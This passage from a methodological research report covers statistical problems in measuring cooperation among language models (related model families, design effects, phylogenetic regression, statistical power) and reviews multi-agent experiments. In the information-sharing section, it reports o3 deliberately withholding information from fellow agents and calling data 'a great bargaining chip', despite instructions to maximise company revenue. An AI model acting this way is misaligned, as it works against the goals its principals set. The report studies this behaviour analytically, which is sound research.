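Hardy and colleagues describe this problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries are fine-tuned versions, merges or compressed copies of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes estimates look too precise. It also gives the largest families the most influence on the results, so a factor analysis may describe differences among versions of one popular model instead of differences among language models in general.

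Hardy and colleagues also estimated that 8.6 per cent of the variance in leaderboard scores was associated with the contributor, 4.2 per cent with the architecture, and 1.9 per cent with the type of tuning or deployment. "Contributor" combines who submitted the model, how well they documented it, and unrecorded differences in training, so it doesn't measure the influence of individual people.

The contributor share looks small partly because 43 per cent of the variance came from differences in benchmark difficulty, which affect all models. Contributors accounted for about 15 per cent of the rest. The shares may differ on other leaderboards, but this result suggests that grouping models by architecture alone would miss an important source of dependence.

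### When a developer's style looks like a factor

Suppose a study includes equal numbers of models from two developers, with the same average capability in each group. One developer trains its models to be agreeable, which raises their scores in three cooperation games to 0.4 standard deviations above what capability predicts. The other developer's models score 0.4 below. This difference alone adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the correlation between any two of the games, as much as the cooperation factor did in the six-test example.

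A factor analysis can't use the correlations to distinguish these two cases. The agreeable developer may have made its models more cooperative, but it may also have made them wordier or more likely to accept whatever a partner proposes, and the factor would combine all these effects. Testing ten models from each developer would give a precise estimate of the difference, but the study would still contain only two training styles.

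Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the benchmark scores behind Epoch's capabilities index. The first component captured about half the variance and represented general capability. The second gave positive weights to several agentic benchmarks and negative weights to tests of vision and very difficult mathematics.

The analyst first interpreted the second component as a combination of skills, until a colleague recognised that it tracked Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks the component probably reflects Anthropic's priorities, since the company has focused on programming and other agentic tasks.

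This component was only borderline significant compared with random data. Epoch AI had also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. If those were often from the same family, this would have made related models look even more alike. The example is still a useful warning for cooperation research, because the tests in a component can suggest a plausible skill when the component mainly separates models by developer. Researchers who find a cooperation factor should therefore publish each model's score on that factor and name the model's developer.

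### The effective number of models

Survey researchers have a standard way to estimate how much information they lose by sampling people from the same households or towns. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, recommends applying the same reasoning to repeated answers from one model. If each group has m members, and any two members of a group correlate at ρ, the variance of an average is larger than it would be with independent observations by a factor of

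1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This is the design effect, and dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective number. Kumar and colleagues tested 41 models from twelve families, an average of 3.4 per family. If models in a family correlate at 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 2.4 × 0.6, or about 2.45, and the 41 models provide as much information as 17 independent ones. The 0.6 is an assumption; a correlation of 0.2 would give an effective number of 28, and 0.9 would give 13.

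The effective number of models is lower still because the families differ in size. Ten of the 41 models are from the Qwen3 family, and four of those ten repeat other entries with reasoning switched on. For a simple average of all the models, accounting for family size lowers the effective number from 17 to about 12, still assuming a correlation of 0.6. Giving less weight to models from large families would raise it to about 16.

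A family of m models counts as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent models, where ρ is the correlation between models in the same family. At ρ = 0.6, ten Qwen3 models count as about 1.6 independent models, and adding more could never raise that above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. At the same ρ, twelve families could never count as more than 20 independent models, however many models researchers added from each.

The full design effect applies to an average. For a regression slope, the design effect is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ, where ρₓ and ρₑ are the within-family correlations of the predictor and the residuals. If capability varies as much within families as between them, ρₓ is close to zero and the slope's standard error hardly changes. Almost the full design effect applies when models in the same family are about equally capable.

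The full design effect also applies to repeated rows from one model, because the model's game scores are the same in every row. Kumar and colleagues' analysis of scientific reports has 3,473 rows, or about 84.7 per model. If rows from the same model correlate at 0.2 after accounting for the predictors, which is again an assumption, the design effect is 1 + 83.7 × 0.2, or about 17.7. Ignoring it would make the standard errors too small by a factor of √17.7, or about 4.2.

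Widening the published intervals by that factor changes some of the conclusions. The interval for the coefficient linking weakest-link effort to accuracy grows from 0.008 to 0.030 to −0.03 to 0.07, which includes zero. The coefficient linking O-ring withdrawal to quality remains clearly negative, with an interval of −0.22 to −0.10. Dependence between models in the same family would widen both intervals further.

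The analysis has eleven predictors that vary only between models. With the intercept, it has twelve adjustable values, enough to fit the average report ratings of twelve families exactly, even if the predictors were random numbers. The evidence for any particular coefficient therefore depends on differences between models within the same family.

### Comparing models within families

The most direct remedy is to give each family its own intercept, so that the regression compares models only with others in the same family. Suppose one family has two models with capability scores of 40 and 50 and cooperation scores of 60 and 55. A second family has two models with capability scores of 70 and 80 and cooperation scores of 80 and 75. A line fitted to all four points has a slope of +0.55, suggesting that more capable models cooperate more. With a separate intercept for each family, the slope is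 −0.5, because the more capable model in each family cooperates less.

Both slopes describe the data correctly. The first helps predict the cooperation score of a model from an unknown developer, while the second is closer to how the score changes when a developer makes its model more capable. Even the second doesn't isolate the effect of capability, since a developer may change several other things between models.

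Fitting twelve family intercepts and eleven other predictors to 41 models leaves only 18 degrees of freedom for estimating the residual variance. Families with a single model, such as GPT-OSS and Mistral in this sample, no longer contribute to the slope estimates once they have their own intercepts. The intercepts may also remove real cooperative skill. If a developer successfully trains all its models to cooperate, its family intercept absorbs the improvement, much as partialling out capability removes cooperative skill that depends on reasoning.

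Random intercepts are a compromise that assumes the families' levels come from a common distribution. This pulls estimates for small families towards the average and keeps some information from comparisons between families. Hardy and colleagues included random effects for contributors in their latent regression. Random intercepts can be misleading if a family's level is related to its capability, for instance because the developers of the strongest models also do the most to make them agreeable.

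Having only a few families also makes it hard to estimate how much they differ. In Kumar and colleagues' regression on game behaviour, the standard deviation between families was 0.084, with an interval from 0.030 to 0.163, so families could matter a little or a great deal.

Another option is to keep the original coefficients and compute cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for any pattern of dependence within a group. These errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, a range that includes twelve model families, tests that should have a false-positive rate of 5 per cent have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent.

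### Phylogenetic regression

Families are a crude way to describe how models are related, since two versions of one model resemble each other more than two models that only share a developer. Biologists face the same problem when they compare species. Lions and tigers share many traits because they have a recent common ancestor, so they don't provide independent evidence of how those traits evolved.

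Phylogenetic regression handles this by replacing the assumption of independent residuals with a matrix V of expected correlations, based on how closely each pair is related. The coefficients are then

b = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y,

where y contains the outcomes and X the predictors. The inverse of V gives less weight to observations with close relatives in the sample. Suppose that an analyst wants the average of three models, two of which correlate at 0.8, while the third is unrelated to either. An ordinary average gives each model a weight of 33 per cent. This method gives the two relatives 26 per cent each and the third model 47 per cent.

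For language models, a matrix like this could come from the method in *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024). They gave each model the beginnings of lines of mathematics or code and sampled its continuations. They then scored how similar two models' continuations were, from 0 to 1, using only the first four characters of each continuation because models divide words into pieces differently. They found that 128 beginnings with 32 samples each were a good compromise between precision and the cost of running the models.

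Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and it largely grouped them into their known families. For five models with published histories, all derived from Mistral 7B, it reconstructed the correct family tree from the mathematics samples but misplaced the root when using the code samples.

They didn't use the similarities in a phylogenetic regression, but doing so would be straightforward. Their measure is a cosine similarity, so a table of its values is always a valid correlation matrix and could serve as V. The analyst could also multiply all the correlations between different models by a number between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, in case relatedness matters less for cooperation than for continuing a line of code.

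The analogy with biology is imperfect. Common ancestors of living species are usually extinct, whereas Mistral 7B was in the same sample as its descendants. A merged model has several parents, which a table of similarities can represent but a family tree can't. Chat services also add hidden text to prompts, which distorts comparisons between closed models. Above all, two models that continue mathematical text in the same way may have been trained very differently in how to treat a partner.

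### Leaving out one family at a time

Leaving out each family in turn tests whether a finding extends to developers outside the analysis. Yax and colleagues expected scores within a family to be highly correlated, so they used this test when predicting benchmark scores from similarities between models. They predicted each family's scores from a fit to all the other families. Across six benchmarks, predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68.

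Researchers could predict how well each family's models work in teams, first from capability scores alone and then with cooperation scores added. If the cooperation scores improve predictions for new models from known families but not for models from families left out of the fit, they probably measure family style. Researchers should also report how the coefficients change when each family is left out in turn. In Kumar and colleagues' data, leaving out Qwen3 would remove almost a quarter of the models.

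Models can pass this test without being independent. Kim and colleagues' results imply that the remaining families may share errors with the one left out, particularly if they are all very accurate. The two almost identical models from Google and Writer would also be in different families. Grouping models by measured similarity as well as by developer would catch some of these cases.

### Power and prior assumptions

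Before running a study, researchers can estimate whether it is large enough to detect the effect they hope to find. They simulate thousands of sets of scores for the models they plan to test, using the real family sizes, an assumed correlation within families and a true effect of the hoped-for size, and run the planned analysis on each set. The share of sets in which the analysis detects the effect is the study's power. Repeating the simulation with a true effect of zero shows how often the analysis produces false positives.

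A rough calculation shows why the effective number of models matters. If cooperation and teamwork scores have a partial correlation of 0.3 after controlling for capability, a test on 41 independent models would detect it about 47 per cent of the time. If the models are related and their effective number is only 17, that falls to about 20 per cent.

Westfall and Yarkoni put the sample needed to detect a partial correlation of 0.3 at about 80 observations, assuming independent data and a perfectly measured control variable. With a design effect of 2.45, the study would need nearly 200 models from almost 60 families. These numbers are too high if the scores vary a lot within families, because they apply the full design effect.

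Informative priors can make estimates from small samples more stable. A prior is a distribution describing the values that are plausible before seeing the data, and Bayesian analysis combines it with the data. Suppose an analyst expects the correlation between capability and cooperation to be near zero and uses a prior for z with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. Combining this prior with the correlation of 0.16 from eight models gives an estimate of 0.05 and an interval of −0.41 to 0.49.

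The interval is narrower than the original −0.61 to 0.78, but the prior supplies about 69 per cent of the information. An analyst who expected a correlation of about 0.5, with the same uncertainty, would get an estimate of 0.40 from the same data. Researchers should therefore report results under several priors, including one that a sceptic would accept.

Very wide priors do little to prevent extreme coefficients. Kumar and colleagues gave each game coefficient a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Report ratings run from 0 to 1, so under this prior a difference of one standard deviation in a game score could plausibly move a rating across the whole scale. A narrower prior would have pulled the large, opposite coefficients of the two common-pool games towards zero.

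### Why more runs don't replace more models

Running each model more often reduces measurement error, which helps because residuals are often unreliable. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having tested only a few models. If n independent models each complete r runs, the variance of their average score is

(variance between models + variance between runs / r) / n.

Suppose both variances are 1. With ten models and ten runs each, the result is 0.11. Increasing the runs to 1,000 per model lowers it only to 0.10. Testing 20 models with ten runs each lowers it to 0.055 and takes 200 runs in total instead of 10,000.

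Adding prompts or questions does not add points to a correlation across models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* analyses six models on 1,497 questions, which can show whether those six models differ on questions of that kind. But a correlation between capability and cooperation across the models would still have only six points, and it would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

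## Experiments that separate cooperation from competence

The statistical methods described so far require many independent models, and few exist. An experiment can instead compare one model's scores under two conditions, chosen so that its willingness to cooperate affects only one of the scores. The model serves as its own control, and more runs make the comparison more precise.

In an experiment published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yadav and colleagues set up a task in which agents must ask one another for information and answer one another's requests. They then automated one half of the exchange at a time.

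### Sharing information at no cost

Ten agents, all copies of the same model, work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and budgets, divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can send as many messages as they like without penalty, and an agent that sends a piece of information keeps its own copy.

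An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits, but the prompt tells all the agents to maximise the company's total revenue. Helping never reduces the helper's own revenue, unlike contributing in a public goods game. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would therefore have no reason to help or to refuse.

To find the highest achievable score, the researchers wrote a program that requests every missing piece, sends what others request and submits each task as soon as it can. The program takes two rounds to finish a task, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. In practice, it finished 204 because information gradually spread among the agents and some tasks needed fewer requests.

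All eight models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Without any automation, the eight models finished between 6 and 79 per cent as many tasks as the program did.

### Automating one side of the exchange

In one condition, the system requests every missing piece on the agents' behalf in each round, and the model decides whether to send what others ask for. Yadav and colleagues treat the result as a measure of cooperation. In another condition, which they treat as a measure of competence, the system truthfully answers every request, and the model decides what to ask for. The model submits the finished tasks itself in both conditions. The table gives each result as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks.

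| Model | No automation | Requests automated (cooperation) | Answers automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

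OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9 per cent of the ceiling when the system answered requests automatically, but only 15.2 per cent when o3 had to answer them itself. The difference is far larger than the margins of error, although each condition had only five runs. So o3's poor result without automation isn't due to a general lack of ability. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but requested and submitted poorly.

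Small differences in sharing can produce large differences in these scores, because each task needs four pieces. With requests automated, o3 answered 62 per cent of them. If the answers were independent and agents could ask only once, all four pieces would arrive 14 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because agents can ask again in later rounds. Even so, a model that scores 15 per cent may share more than half the time.

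The cooperation score also doesn't measure only cooperation. When requests were automated, o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 per cent and GPT-5-mini from 39 to 19 per cent, although automating half of the work should help a model, or at least do no harm. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests (65 per cent, up from 45), but it submitted only about 70 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95 per cent. o3 submitted 43 per cent of such tasks with requests automated and 100 per cent with answers automated. The stream of automatic requests may have distracted these models from submitting their work, though the experiment didn't test this.

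### Was the withholding deliberate?

The prompt also told each agent to write down its private thoughts. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one example, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

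The paper concludes that the models with low cooperation scores were making deliberate choices. This is plausible for o3. But the phrases appeared in only 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's thoughts and 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's, even though o3-mini's cooperation score was almost as low as o3's. The paper also says the environment had no financial framing, but the prompt showed every agent's revenue in dollars, which may have encouraged the agents to compete.

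Changing the incentives gives stronger evidence than reading the models' written thoughts. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks. Telling it to request what it needed, send what others requested and submit promptly raised its output by only 83 per cent. The difference would make sense if o3 were unwilling to share without a reward.

GPT-5-mini also had high competence and low cooperation, but it gained more from the explicit instructions (99 per cent) than from the bonus (75 per cent). For o3-mini, the gains were 25 and 20 per cent, too close to distinguish. The instructions told agents to answer requests and explained how to do their own work, so the gains could have come from better cooperation or better competence.

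### Checking residuals against the experiment

The experiment provides a more direct measure of cooperation to compare with regression residuals. The correlations below were calculated for this report from the eight models' scores in the table; Yadav and colleagues did not report them.

The scores without automation have a correlation of 0.62 with the cooperation scores. Predicting them from the competence scores gives the line

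predicted score = 12.7 + 0.41 × competence.

The residuals range from +30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to −34 for o3 and correlate at 0.86 with the cooperation scores. Adjusting for competence raises the variance shared with the cooperation scores from 39 to 73 per cent. Leaving out each model in turn gives correlations between 0.73 and 0.94, always higher than the unadjusted correlation.

The residuals can still mislead about individual models. o3-mini and o3 have similar competence and cooperation scores, but o3-mini's residual is close to zero while o3's is the lowest. With eight independent models, a correlation of 0.86 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.97, but these eight may not be independent because four are from OpenAI.

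Controlling for Arena ratings instead of competence would barely change the scores. Arena ratings correlate at only 0.16 with the scores without automation, so the residuals would correlate at 0.99 with the original scores. The residuals' correlation with the cooperation scores would be between 0.49 and 0.74, whatever the relationship between Arena ratings and cooperation. An analyst could then report having controlled for capability, although most of the effect of competence would remain.

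Whether the residuals are useful here therefore depends on the capability measure. The competence score works better because it measures the skills this task requires. Controlling for it may also remove less real cooperative skill from the residuals, since it covers asking for information and submitting tasks but not deciding how to treat a partner.

### Mazes alone and in pairs

Other experiments compare how well a model does a task alone and with a partner. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models find routes through mazes on a six-by-six grid. Each model first worked alone with the full map. It then worked alone with two partial maps, each hiding about half of the squares, that together showed the whole maze. Finally, two copies of the model each received one of these partial maps and had to agree on every move in conversation.

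The solo condition with two partial maps separates the difficulty of combining information from the difficulty of working with a partner. About a third of the models did significantly worse with partial maps than with the full one. Almost all did even worse when they worked in pairs. The comparison isn't perfect, because pairs also had to agree on their route one move at a time.

Many failures came from misunderstandings about how to describe the maze. In one conversation, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither agent noticed at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same either way. A stronger model, o3, avoided this by using its first message to define the coordinates, state the starting position and ask for the missing information.

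Davidson and colleagues tested whether the opening mattered by letting o3 write only the first message before a weaker model took over. The results improved substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the map and couldn't have supplied the solution. Bringing o3 in later, after two weaker models had started the conversation, helped less. This is good evidence that establishing common terms is a specific skill that a model's solo score doesn't capture.

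### Two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic task. Two agents each add a different feature to the same software project, working on separate copies and exchanging messages. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features.

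The table shows results for 652 pairs of features. The percentages are calculated from the published counts. "Retention" is the joint success rate divided by the solo rate. The adjusted figures are the researchers' own and weight each level of task difficulty equally.

| Model | Solo success | Joint success | Gap in points | Retention | Adjusted retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
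| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 8 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 2 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Overall, pairs succeeded 46 per cent less often than single agents. The abstract reports a 30 per cent loss, which doesn't match these counts. MiniMax-M2 lost the most by every measure, so solo ability doesn't fully determine how well pairs do. But GPT-5 retained less of its solo success than Qwen3-Coder before the adjustment for difficulty and slightly more after it.

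Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without letting them communicate. Average success was 17.6 per cent without messages and 17.1 per cent with them. Messages reduced conflicting edits, but the final merging procedure could resolve many of those conflicts anyway. In one failed case, the agents exchanged ten messages about which lines to edit but never settled on a default value for a new setting.

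None of the five models did significantly better when it could message its partner than when it could not. The condition without messages is a better baseline than the solo condition for measuring what communication adds, because the agents divide and merge the work in the same way with or without messages. The joint score may therefore mostly reflect how often two separately written features happen to work together.

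### The trouble with difference scores

The gap between solo and joint success is a difference score. It separates the effect of cooperation from competence only if a given increase in competence raises both scores by the same amount. In the CooperBench results, however, the gap correlates at 0.94 with solo success across the five models, and weak models have small gaps because they have little solo success to lose.

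The problem can occur even when all models cooperate equally well. Suppose a model with ability θ succeeds alone with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the joint task is harder by 1.5 for every model, so the probability of joint success is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − 1.5))).

| Ability θ | Solo success | Joint success | Gap in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 3% | 9 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 32 | 0.36 |
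| 2 | 88% | 62% | 26 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 6 | 0.94 |

The joint task is harder by the same amount for all four models, but the gap is largest for models of middling ability, and retention rises steadily with ability. A reader could wrongly conclude from the gaps that middling models are the worst partners, or from retention that the weakest are. Comparing log-odds, which measure θ directly in this example, would give a difference of 1.5 for each model.

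*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a pattern like the one in the retention column. Among eleven models from seven providers, the weakest lost about half of their solo success when they had to coordinate, and stronger ones lost less. More capable models may be better at coordinating, but joint tasks that are equally hard for every model could produce the same pattern.

Sorting tasks by difficulty doesn't separate cooperation from competence if the difficulty ratings come from the same results used to measure the gap between solo and cooperative success. Khatua and colleagues found the largest gaps on tasks of medium difficulty and suggest that agents struggle to balance technical work with coordination. But they defined difficulty by how often the models solved each task alone, so solo success on the hardest tasks is close to zero by definition and there can be almost no gap.

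Difference scores also tend to be even less reliable than residuals. If solo and joint success have the same variance and a reliability of ρ, and they correlate at r, the reliability of their difference is

(ρ − r) / (1 − r).

With a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.80, this is 0.50, compared with 0.54 for a regression residual.

### When a second agent helps

A related question is whether several agents do better than one on a task that one agent could do alone. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks and three model families, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same.

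The single agent's success rate was the most robust predictor of whether a team would do better or worse. Once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time, adding agents usually didn't help. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94 per cent of configurations on two further benchmarks. The effect also depended heavily on the task. In an earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), it ranged from an 81 per cent improvement on financial analysis to a 70 per cent loss on a planning task set in Minecraft.

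A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, so this result doesn't mean that more capable models cooperate worse. Random error can also create a negative relationship between the baseline and the gain. If chance raises the single agent's baseline score, the team's apparent gain falls by the same amount. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) includes an analysis that separates this built-in effect from a real effect of capability.

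*PACE* (2026) adds that high and low baselines in existing studies come from different benchmarks. A finding that teams help when the baseline is low may therefore mean that teams suit certain kinds of work. The six benchmarks are also very few for estimating how much results vary between tasks. The earlier version reported that the threshold effect remained significant after grouping results by benchmark (p = 0.004), but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* says that the interaction behind it is not significant after this correction. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between one agent and several, not a universal principle.

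### Designs from research on people

Most of these experiments pair a model with copies of itself, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is a good partner in general. An alternative is to vary the partners, as *Team Players* (Weidmann and Deming, 2021) did with people. The study tested people's individual skills and then randomly assigned them to several teams in turn. It predicted each team's performance from its members' skills and looked for people whose teams consistently did better than predicted.

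Suppose a person's four teams beat their predictions by 6, 2, 5 and 3 points. That person's estimated contribution beyond their own skill is the average, 4 points. Some of this may be due to good teammates, but with random assignment, the teammates' influence averages out over many teams. If chance alone typically moves a team's result by 8 points, the average of four teams has a standard error of 4 points, so four teams would be too few to show that this person makes a difference.

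Researchers can form many teams more easily with language models than with people. They could measure each model's solo performance, randomly assign different models to teams, and estimate how much each one adds to its teams beyond what its solo performance predicts. This estimate would still be a kind of residual, but the prediction would come from solo work on similar tasks instead of a general benchmark.

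An experiment would need to vary the partners and which one speaks first, because both can affect the result. When Davidson and colleagues paired o3 with GPT-4.1-mini, the average score was 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means the pair reached the goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used an item response model to separate people's ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with an AI system. A simple version gives person i a solo ability θ_i and a collaborative ability κ_i, and gives question j a difficulty δ_j:

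probability of success alone = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

probability of success together = 1/(1 + e^(−(κ_i − δ_j))).

People don't all have to answer the same questions, as long as enough questions overlap, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difference κ_i − θ_i also avoids the distortions in the table of four abilities, where it would be −1.5 for every language model. If working together makes every question harder by the same amount, the statistical model can't distinguish that from everyone having less collaborative ability, but it can still show who loses more than others.

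### One environment at a time

An experiment can show that a model withholds information in one task even though it has the competence to do better, but not that it would behave the same way elsewhere. For example, o3 had the lowest cooperation score of the eight models in the information-sharing task, but in the maze task it was the strong partner whose opening message helped weaker models succeed.

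These results are compatible because the tasks require different things. The maze has no individual rewards, so an agent has nothing to bargain for. Success depends mainly on making itself understood, so the maze measures a communication skill. In the information-sharing task, agents can easily understand a request, but each has its own revenue and may treat information as something to trade, so the task mostly measures willingness to share.

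Results can change even within one environment. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to 20, the maximum number of tasks rose from 204 to 400. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output rose from 161 tasks to 293, but DeepSeek-R1's stayed at a little over 80, so its share of the maximum fell by about half. To test whether the cooperation measured in these experiments is a stable property of a model, researchers would have to run the same models through several environments, automate the competence each environment requires, and check whether the same models cooperate most in each.
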